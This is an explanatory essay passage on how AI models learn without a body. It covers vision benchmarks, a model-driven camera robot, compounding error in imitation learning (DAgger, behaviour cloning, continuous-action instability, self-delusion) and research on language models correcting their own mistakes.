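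This is surprising, because colour was the easiest of the three for sighted people to put into words. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues argue that blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can infer that they have fur and are shaped somewhat like birds. Such inferences work less well for exceptions. When sorting by texture, only the sighted volunteers put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs in a separate group. Colour is even harder to infer, since polar bears, sheep and swans are all white but have little else in common.

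*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) compares how blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 judged the number of colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. Blind people reasoned from an object's purpose, for example that a fairy-tale book is colourful because it has to hold a child's attention. Their estimates correlated with those of sighted people at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 between sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of each group at about 0.5. Like the people, it gave more colours to objects whose colours serve a purpose. It explained its answer about an instruction manual by referring to "most I've seen".

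GPT-4 is an imperfect substitute for a mind without sight, however, because it may have learned from images. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained exclusively on text, while Qihui Xu and colleagues class GPT-4 among the models that learned from images. If images did contribute, the result is weaker evidence of what text can teach.

Blind people can handle objects such as a book or a banana, which a text-only model can't do. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* compared the silent gestures that blind and sighted people made for different words. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or awkward to handle, but just as often for things people pick up and use. Research on blindness supports the view that language and inference can largely make up for one missing sense, but the people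 studied had their other senses and could move, so it can't show how much a learner with no senses would know.

### Seeing without a body

Most leading models now learn from images as well as text, but they still make visual errors that people rarely would. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, they succeeded on an average of 86% of these sets.

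A model that classified the wrong answers attributed 73% of them to visual perception, and a second model gave nearly the same share. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounts another 23%. These shares partly reflect the choice of questions, since 58% of the questions included an image. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the figures don't show how often models misread pictures in ordinary use.

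Thinking for longer helped much less with pictures than with symbols. When the researchers lowered the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on the repeated test fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. More reasoning lets a model recheck a sum, but it can't recover a detail the model missed in the image. People showed the opposite pattern from the models, scoring highest on vision (84%) and lowest on mathematics and symbols (76%) in a larger set of draft questions.

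*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) reports much lower scores on 2,876 visual questions, each answered correctly by three people independently. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 65.6% right when allowed three tries, and 27.5% of the counting questions. The same model answered 96.8% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try. Much of the difference probably arises because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably.

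Neither benchmark shows that these errors come from lacking a body. The human volunteers also worked from still pictures, so they didn't need to move or touch anything to answer. An embodiment theorist could reply that the volunteers had learned to see by moving around, as Held's kittens did. But neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 has a body, and on the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, Astra scored 90% on the repeated test and Fable scored 31%. Whatever explains that difference might also narrow the gap between models and people.

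### Finding out by looking

Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, used GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model, to control a small two-wheeled robot with a camera and no touch sensors. They describe the model as trained only on text and images, with no practice in a body or a simulator. After each movement, the model received a new picture and chose whether to drive forwards, reverse or turn, and by how much. Its first task was to find and touch a plush penguin, which it did in four of five trials. When asked to knock the penguin over, it succeeded in two of five trials, found the penguin without toppling it in one, and failed to find it in the other two. With so few trials and no other controller for comparison, these results show that the model can sometimes do these tasks but not how reliably.

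The model could infer to some extent how its movements changed what it saw. In one run, it drove forwards until the toy penguin disappeared from the picture, inferred that the penguin was now to its left, and turned that way to find it. But it steered inefficiently, often advancing before it had turned to face the penguin, so it approached in a spiral.

One knock-down run shows that a model can lack knowledge about a physical situation and still correct its error, using only a camera and the ability to move. The robot drove into the penguin and ended up pressed so closely against it that the camera couldn't show whether the penguin had fallen. The model couldn't have learned that from its training, and it had no sense of touch. It reversed the robot 14 centimetres to get a better view, saw that the penguin was still standing, and hit it again. Then it backed up once more and saw that the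 penguin had toppled.

This works only if the missing fact is visible and the model reads the picture correctly. The touching mission failed once, when the robot got stuck against a table leg that it couldn't feel. A bump sensor would have provided the missing signal without teaching the model anything about tables. In another run, the model misread what the camera showed. It had worked out that the penguin was just out of view to the left, but it turned too little to see it, mistook a different toy in the distance for the penguin, and set off towards that toy.

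## Why do small errors grow when an agent has learned only from records?

In the robot's search for the penguin, one small steering error led to a larger one. An agent whose errors always grew this way could never finish a long task. Errors build up faster when the agent rarely repairs them and when its training didn't cover the situations they lead to.

### Errors with and without repair

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called language models that write one token at a time "doomed". LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

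P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong (e = 0.01), about 37% of answers are still correct after 100 tokens, but only about 0.004% after 1,000. The chance that an answer is still correct halves roughly every 70 tokens (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*), or every 700 if e is 0.001. Coding agents regularly write working programs much longer than 1,000 tokens, so either their errors are far rarer or the formula leaves something out.

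Miranda points out that the formula assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no repair. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun has conceded that independence is a strong assumption. This assumption can also be too optimistic, since experiments have found that a language model's earlier errors can make later ones more likely. But the no-repair assumption matters most for error correction. Under it, the agent that broke the invoice function and then fixed it would count as a failure.

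The alternative that Miranda suggests has two states, on track and off track. At each step, an agent that is on track leaves it with probability e, and an agent that is off track returns with probability r. If pₜ is the probability of being on track after t steps, then

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)pₜ + r(1 − pₜ).

In the long run, departures and returns balance, so ep = r(1 − p), which gives a long-run share of time on track of

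p* = r/(e + r).

An agent that starts on track approaches this share according to pₜ = p* + (1 − p*)(1 − e − r)ᵗ. Setting r to zero gives back LeCun's formula. With an error rate of 0.01, the results for several repair rates are:

| Repair rate r | On track after 100 steps | On track in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 39% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 95% |

An agent with a repair rate r of 0.2 takes five steps on average to recover, and it can keep going more or less indefinitely. The rate depends on several stages of error correction. If an agent notices an error half the time, finds the cause in half of those cases and then repairs it four times in five, r is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If it never notices the error, as with a silent failure, r is zero however good it is at repairs.

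The two-state model overestimates recovery when some errors are irreversible. Suppose one error in 20 can't be undone, like an email sent to the wrong person. The chance of avoiding all such errors is then about 95% after 100 steps and about 60% after 1,000. LeCun's formula applies again to these errors, but with an error rate 20 times lower.

Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to the success rates of models that work with a proof checker, but reports no results. LeCun now seems to allow that errors can be corrected. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that systems that generate many answers and select the best are no longer "pure" language models, and that a system can run programs and check proofs to rate its own output. A coding agent that runs tests arguably falls outside the original argument too.

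### Copying an expert who rarely goes wrong

The two-state model takes the repair rate as given, but an agent has to learn how to get back on track. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of situations and expert actions. If the expert rarely goes off track, the recordings contain few examples of getting back.

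Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the expected number of errors made by an agent trained only on records can grow with the square of the number of steps in a task. Suppose a robot has learned from recordings in which the operator always grasps the cup cleanly. In situations like those recorded, it has a small chance of error at each step. But if it closes its hand two centimetres too far to the left, it sees images unlike any in the recordings, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong.

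Call the horizon T. The first mistake comes at step t with probability at most ε, and it spoils that step and all those after it, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come, the expected number of mistakes is at most

ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is never more than T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that allows about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no after-effects. Doubling the horizon to 200 raises the figure to about 20. Computer scientists call this growth compounding error.

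No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions, because the worst case does occur in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but later has to work from its own previous prediction. Its expected number of mistakes is exactly what the two-state model gives when the repair rate equals the error rate. The predictor is as likely to recover after a mistake as it is to make one after a correct prediction, so in the long run half its predictions are wrong. Language models go through a similar change, from continuing text written by others in pretraining to continuing their own text in use.

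Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Researchers first train the learner on the expert's runs and then let it act. For each situation the learner gets into, the expert supplies the action it would have taken. The researchers add these examples to the data, retrain the learner on everything and repeat. The training data then includes situations like the missed cup, along with the right response to them.

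To see why this helps, let u be the most that one mistake can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations it actually gets into, its total extra cost is at most uTε. The proof starts with a run entirely by the expert, then lets the learner take the first step, then the first two, and so on until it takes all T. Each change adds at most uε. With u = 5 and the same numbers as before, the bound is 0.5.

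The gain depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small as tasks get longer. If the mistake can't be undone, such as breaking a cup, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying. The two values of ε are also measured in different situations, and a learner may find it harder to keep its error rate low in the messy situations it creates.

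Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on video games. In a racing game, a person demonstrated laps of a track that floats in space. A learner that only copied these laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because they were much alike and showed few recoveries. A learner trained with DAgger had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the copying learner often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings didn't show what to do right next to an obstacle. Learners could get free if they had been stuck during training and received the expert's advice there.

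Neither learner had a body. They needed corrections for their own mistakes, which they could get just as well in a game as with a robot. DAgger helped less on a task closer to text. When the learner read handwritten words letter by letter, with only its previous guess feeding into the next, DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### When clean recordings are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain copying can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. They analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use in pretraining. For each action the expert took, the loss is −log q, where q is the probability the policy gave that action. Summed over a run, this equals −log of the probability the policy gave the expert's whole sequence of actions, so it measures how well the policy copies entire runs.

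The reasoning is simplest when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If a policy departs from that expert at some point in 5% of runs, the chance that it matches 100 recorded runs exactly is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, regardless of how many steps each run has. A policy that matches many recordings will therefore probably follow the expert from start to finish in nearly all new runs, so it will seldom reach an unfamiliar situation.

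In general, the expected loss compared with the expert is at most about

R × log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses among, and n is the number of recorded runs. The horizon doesn't appear. If longer tasks offer proportionally more reward, so that R equals T, the loss grows with T instead of T². Under the same conditions, Foster and colleagues proved that letting the learner consult the expert during practice gives no better guarantee unless one assumes more about the policies.

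One of the conditions is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Another is that the learner uses the same policy at every step, so that what it learns at one step applies at the others. The learner in the racing game probably did not meet the first condition, because it steered by a linear formula applied to a 25-by-19-pixel image, which could hardly reproduce a person's steering exactly.

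In experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, learners trained with this loss did not fall further behind the expert as the horizon grew. Transformers generating text showed broadly the same pattern, but less clearly. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that existing theory is too coarse to capture. But their result removes the simplest reason to think that errors must compound in a model trained on text.

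### Why movements are harder to copy than words

A model can choose exactly the word a person would have chosen, but its steering angle will always be slightly off because there are infinitely many possible angles. More recordings make the difference smaller but don't eliminate it. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues relies on matching the expert's actions exactly most of the time, so it doesn't apply to an expert with precise, continuous movements. Success in imitating such an expert depends on whether small differences die out or grow.

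Small errors can grow even in a stable system, meaning one in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step, roughly as it does for a ball in a bowl. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They constructed tasks that are stable both when left alone and when the expert is in control. On these tasks, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings of the expert can end up with an error at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the smallest achievable copying error, up to a fixed limit, where T is the number of steps. Going from 100 steps to 200 multiplies 1.05ᵀ by about 130, but it multiplies T² by only four.

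The proof relies on two systems that look the same in the recordings but need opposite corrections. For example, a driver reversing a car and a driver reversing a car with a trailer both hold the wheel still while everything stays straight. If the back drifts to the left, they have to turn the wheel in opposite directions. A learner that had only recordings of perfectly straight reversing, which didn't show whether there was a trailer, couldn't know which way to turn.

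In the actual construction, the expert stays on a line in the part of the task that matters, and the recordings never show a sideways displacement. Suppose that the learner responds to a displacement x with a push of ax. For one choice of the construction's numbers, each step multiplies the displacement by

1.4 + a in one system, and −0.9 + a in the other.

The expert for the first system uses a = −1.4 and the expert for the second uses a = 0.9, so each removes the displacement in one step. A learner that picks the wrong expert's response multiplies the size of the displacement by 2.3 at each step. The best compromise, a = −0.25, multiplies it by 1.15 in both systems, so a displacement of a tenth of a millimetre grows to about 11 centimetres after 50 steps.

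Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, because motion along the line damps sideways motion. But the expert in the recordings cancels this damping, so a learner that copies the expert faithfully cancels it too. The learner also can't treat tiny displacements differently, because a smooth policy has to respond in proportion to them. The initial tiny displacement comes from another part of the task, where no learner can copy the expert exactly.

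When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, the policy got better at predicting the expert's actions during training but performed worse when it was run. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy. Frequent feedback was harmful here because the learner responded to it wrongly.

These are worst cases, chosen to be difficult. Foster and colleagues tested a two-legged walker that also has continuous actions, and its learner showed no such growth. The theorem establishes that stability alone isn't enough to prevent exponential error, but not how often robots meet such tasks.

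### Ways out, and where they stop working

The theorem covers policies that are smooth, react only to the current situation, and have no randomness that depends on that situation. Giving up any of these conditions can help. With action chunking, a policy predicts several actions at a time and carries them out without taking new observations in between. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that long enough chunks prevent exponential error if the system is stable without feedback, because that stability damps each error before the policy can overreact to it. Many robot arms meet this condition because a fast low-level controller moves the hand to whatever position the policy specifies.

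Diffusion policies, which are popular in robotics, produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. Their randomness can vary with the situation, which is useful when two opposite corrections are equally plausible. A policy that picks one of the two at random removes the error with probability ½ at each step, so after ten steps the error has less than a 0.1% chance of remaining. But in the rare runs where every guess is wrong, the error becomes very large. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy did better than plain behaviour cloning, and adding action chunks improved it further.

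Remembering earlier steps can also help. An agent can push once, see which way the displacement changes, work out which system it is in, and then correct the error. A language-model agent could in principle do the same from its transcript, much as the penguin robot reversed to see whether its first push had worked.

None of these changes to the policy works in general when the system is unstable, like a broom balanced on a palm. Action chunking fails because nothing damps an error between observations. Random guesses and memory can work in one-dimensional systems, but Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in unstable systems with enough dimensions, every policy learned from the expert's recordings alone has exponentially growing error on at least one task. Presumably, with more dimensions, the agent has too many possible responses to sort out in the time it has. In the systems they constructed,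 errors can double at each step, so a deviation of 0.001 passes 1 after ten steps.

Changing the recordings can keep small errors from growing. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that even simple behaviour cloning keeps errors under control if the expert keeps the system steady and the recorded situations are spread out enough around the expert's usual path. The recordings then show how to correct deviations from that path, even in systems that are unstable without the expert. Zhang and colleagues describe a practical way to get such recordings by adding random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so the expert has to keep recovering from small disturbances. In a simulated running task, this did about as well as methods that consult the expert repeatedly, and the learner didn't have to make the mistakes itself.

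### Taking a guess for evidence

Spread-out recordings still don't help if they leave out something the expert knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

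The model makes perfect predictions about the expert. When it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. By Bayes' rule,

P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = P(opened 1 | prize in 1) × P(prize in 1) / P(opened 1) = (1 × ½)/½ = 1.

Now the model has to act for itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats its own choice like the expert's, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, the calculation would have given the same probability for that box. The real chance is still ½, and Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion.

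Their solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's did not, so the model was equally likely to open box 1 in either case. Writing do(opened 1) for a choice that the model made itself,

P(prize in 1 | do(opened 1)) = (½ × ½)/½ = ½.

The model no longer infers anything from the action about what was true beforehand, but it can still learn from what it finds in the box. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the efference copy in animals.

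A coding agent could make the same mistake. A person who writes a line that reads an entry called "vat_rate" from a settings file has usually looked at the file. A model that has learned from such code may write the line with a guessed name, then treat that line as evidence that the entry exists.

The frog is obvious once the box is open, but noisy feedback may not correct the delusion. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice between five slot machines, where the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any one of the others, should fall to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But if the model counts its own choice as an expert's, that choice multiplies the odds by six (0.6/0.1). Together,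 the two updates double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after trying it and losing.

A model that made this mistake settled on the wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. A model that treated its actions as interventions tried more machines and was mostly choosing the best one by the end of all three runs. The small models that repeated failed tool calls behaved similarly, although copying from the transcript could explain that without any false inference.

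To train a model to avoid the delusion, Ortega and colleagues let it choose an action and then have the expert reveal the right one. DAgger works similarly, but its purpose is to prepare a learner for unfamiliar situations, so a learner that copied the expert perfectly would gain little from it. The delusion, however, persists even in a model that has unlimited data and has learned the recordings perfectly. Recordings alone can't correct it, because if the model picks box 2 where the expert picked box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Another recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't show this either, since the prize was in box 2 that time.

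Self-delusion disappears if the model can see what the expert saw, and it matters little if the model's observations reveal most of the hidden information. Standard reinforcement learning also avoids it in principle, because it treats actions as choices and learns only from their results. Self-delusion is therefore mainly a danger for models that have learned to act by predicting what people do.

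### Which agents need interaction most

Of the agents these results cover, a robot that copies flawless demonstrations of an unstable task is the least able to rely on clean recordings alone, especially if the operator could see or feel something the robot can't. Its errors can grow exponentially, no change to its policy is sure to stop them, and the recordings don't show which correction to make. A robot arm with a good low-level controller needs interaction less, because action chunking may be enough.

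An agent that acts through text or code is least vulnerable to compounding error. It can match an expert's actions exactly, and its errors grow at most with the square of the horizon. It still needs interaction, such as opening the settings file, to find out what the people who wrote its training text knew but didn't write down.

None of this mathematics refers to a body as such. Physical tasks are harder because they involve continuous movements and are sometimes unstable, and both are equally true in a good simulation. A person demonstrating with added noise can provide the corrective experience, so it doesn't have to be the agent's own. But somebody has to disturb the physical system, or an accurate simulation of it, to find out how it responds.

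Most of these theorems concern agents that only imitate, whereas current language-model agents also practise through reinforcement learning, much of it in software. If the theory applies to these agents, they should recover well from errors in the kinds of software they have practised with, and less well from errors in physical tasks they know only from other people's records.

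## Can a language model catch its own mistakes with no outside signal?

A model attempts intrinsic self-correction when it rereads its own answer without a test result, a camera image or a user's reply to help. In 2023, models usually did this badly. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models by having them answer questions, review their answers for problems, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

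Earlier studies reported gains from self-correction, but the researchers used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. The answer key is external feedback, and it kept the model from changing answers that were already right.

Suppose a model gets a share a of its answers right at first. A review then spoils a share b of the right answers and fixes a share f of the wrong ones. Its new accuracy is

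a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f,

so the review helps only if (1 − a)f is larger than ab. At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5%, spoiling one right answer in 20 costs 4.8 points, while fixing every wrong answer gains only 4.5. An accurate model therefore has to be very good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were not.

They also suggested that asking a model to review its answer may only push it away from its best attempt, because the request adds no information about the question. But a person who rechecks a sum often finds a mistake without learning anything new, because a second look can provide the extra work that checking takes.

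### Errors that models correct only for other people

A model that leaves an error in place may lack the knowledge to fix it, or may fail to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the model's own reply starts with the wrong answer, and the model continues from there. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it must have the knowledge.

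Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error and 21% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, which is trained to write out its thinking at length before it answers.

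The likely cause is the text that developers use for fine-tuning. Tsui counted phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "however" and "hold on". In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained none. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. People tidy up the answers they write for fine-tuning, so the model is trained on few examples of recovering from a mistake, like the learner that copied clean laps of the racing game.

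Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, with no further training. It raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy from 57% to 90%, about the same as its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning another model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. The test problems involved maths but over 98% of those examples did not, so the model probably learned a general habit of rechecking.

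Every answer in these tests contained an error, however, so they don't show what "Wait" does after a right answer, where it might do the same damage as the review requests of 2023. Tsui also planted the errors. When models were shown their own real mistakes as if a user had made them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

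An agent's earlier errors stay in its transcript while it works. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests how these errors affect later steps, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, it receives one of the words and adds the matching number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first group tested, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

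The models' error rate rose as the task went on, although the simplest formula for error growth assumes a constant rate. To test whether the growing length of the transcript explained the rise, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they made more new errors as the share of errors in the history increased.

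The researchers call this self-conditioning. A model that has learned to produce likely continuations may treat a series of wrong sums as a pattern to continue. Larger models handled long transcripts better, but they still showed self-conditioning. It may also matter in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues estimated from notes on failed runs that something similar occurred in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores, and 20% of failures in GAIA, a test for general assistants.

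Thinking before each answer removed the effect. In thinking mode, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one of only correct answers. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Working out each turn afresh may also have helped, since their written thoughts did not refer to earlier answers. Deleting old turns from the transcript also helped a model that didn't think first. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn was less effective, because the checks used up the space for text and sometimes contained new arithmetic errors.

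Starting afresh is harder when the earlier error was made on the same problem the model is trying to solve. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to verify each solution before writing their own. Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy on competition maths. On one set of problems, a single wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 lost less than one point on that set and about six on another.

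Labelling the draft as wrong did not restore the open models' accuracy on most tests. In a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers, their new attempts were structurally closer to the wrong draft than attempts made without it. GPT-OSS-20B got steadily worse when it repeatedly revised its own answers, but taking a majority vote among independent attempts improved its results. At least for weaker models, deleting a failed attempt and starting again may work best. A robot's transcript can also be deleted, but that does not put back a cup the robot moved during the failed attempt.

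### How rewards for right answers produce backtracking

Developers can train a model to go back over its reasoning without showing it any examples of doing so. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they did this with a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, each consisting of some reasoning and a final answer.
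2. A program compares each answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. There is a separate reward for using the required format.
3. Another calculation turns each attempt's reward r into an advantage, A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation), using the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards.
4. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once.

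If four of the 16 attempts are right, and all use the required format, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6.

Suppose that one of the attempts that reached the right answer made a mistake, wrote "wait", and fixed it. Training makes everything in that attempt more likely, including the correction. Attempts that made the same mistake and carried on mostly ended in wrong answers, so training makes carrying on less likely. Nobody has to mark the mistake or reward reflection specifically. But training also makes the mistake in the successful attempt more likely, because the reward applies to all of the attempt's text.

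During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a high-school maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. The answer checker supplied external feedback throughout training, but the finished model can recheck its reasoning without the checker. Like a DAgger learner, the model had practised in situations that its own mistakes created, but it received a score for each attempt instead of an expert's advice at each step.

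This method teaches a model nothing when all 16 attempts earn the same reward, as often happens on problems the model has already mastered. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a workaround in which the model continues from part of a wrong solution. In one version, the researchers chose the starting point so that the model would succeed about half the time. Training this way made models better at recovering from misleading early reasoning.

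### A new skill or an old habit?

Sceptics argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at producing what it could already produce occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models without the training produced correct answers when given 128 or 1,024 attempts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's base model already used words like "aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, but this did not necessarily make it more accurate. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reflections by reasoning models confirm the answer they already have.

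So a model that writes "wait" isn't necessarily correcting a mistake. A better test is to put the model in a situation where something has already gone wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, using a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a coding task and a grid game called FrozenLake. They put the model from before and after reinforcement learning into identical situations and sampled 16 actions from each version.

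| | Coding | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations where the trained version acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Situations after an inserted error where it acted better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks finished after an error, before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks finished after an error, after training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

With reinforcement learning, the model's actions after errors got better, while its ordinary actions got slightly worse. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning trains correction itself, because if it had only sharpened the model's existing answers, ordinary actions should have improved too. The agents received results from the program or game, so this was not purely intrinsic correction. But both versions received such results, so the difference came from what they had learned to do with them.

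In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) found that training on pure reasoning both released an old habit and taught the model something new. They trained a very small Qwen3 model on maths and split the changes to its weights into two parts. One part lay along six directions identified from the model's outputs before training. This part mainly released a habit of writing longer solutions and raised accuracy by 15.7 percentage points on its own. The remaining changes added another 8.3 to 11.7 points and made the model better at recovering when the researchers corrupted its reasoning.

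Reasoning training may teach a model to backtrack by connecting that behaviour to a representation the model already has. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity in a Llama model. Strengthening this pattern made a reasoning model derived from that Llama backtrack, but it did not have this effect in the original Llama.

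An agent can get better at recovering from mistakes while its individual steps get worse. As Zhu and colleagues trained their coding agent, its score on whole tasks rose by 0.33, but the average quality of its steps fell by 0.10. That trade-off is worthwhile when the agent can rerun a program, but not when a step can't be undone.

### When a second look helps

Asking a model to review its own answer works better now than in 2023, but the benefit depends heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, though none was among the strongest available by late 2026. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a logical formula. Another used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The table shows accuracy before and after the review.

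| Model | Logical formulas | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 11% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 13.5% → 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for formulas, 2.5 for questions) | 97% → 100% | 34% → 35% |

Values that satisfy a formula can be very hard to find, but they are easy to check because the formula contains everything needed for the check. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers on this task from right to wrong. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 11% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. Only 11% of its original answers were right, so it lost about three-quarters of them. Some of its corrections may have been lucky guesses.

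The same pattern appeared in a broader reasoning benchmark, where reviews helped more on the parts with answers that were easier to verify. The rank correlation was 0.65, although other language models had rated how easy the answers were to verify. The stronger Gemini Pro models gained little from a review on most tasks. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models may already correct themselves while reasoning towards their first answer.

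### What thinking can't supply

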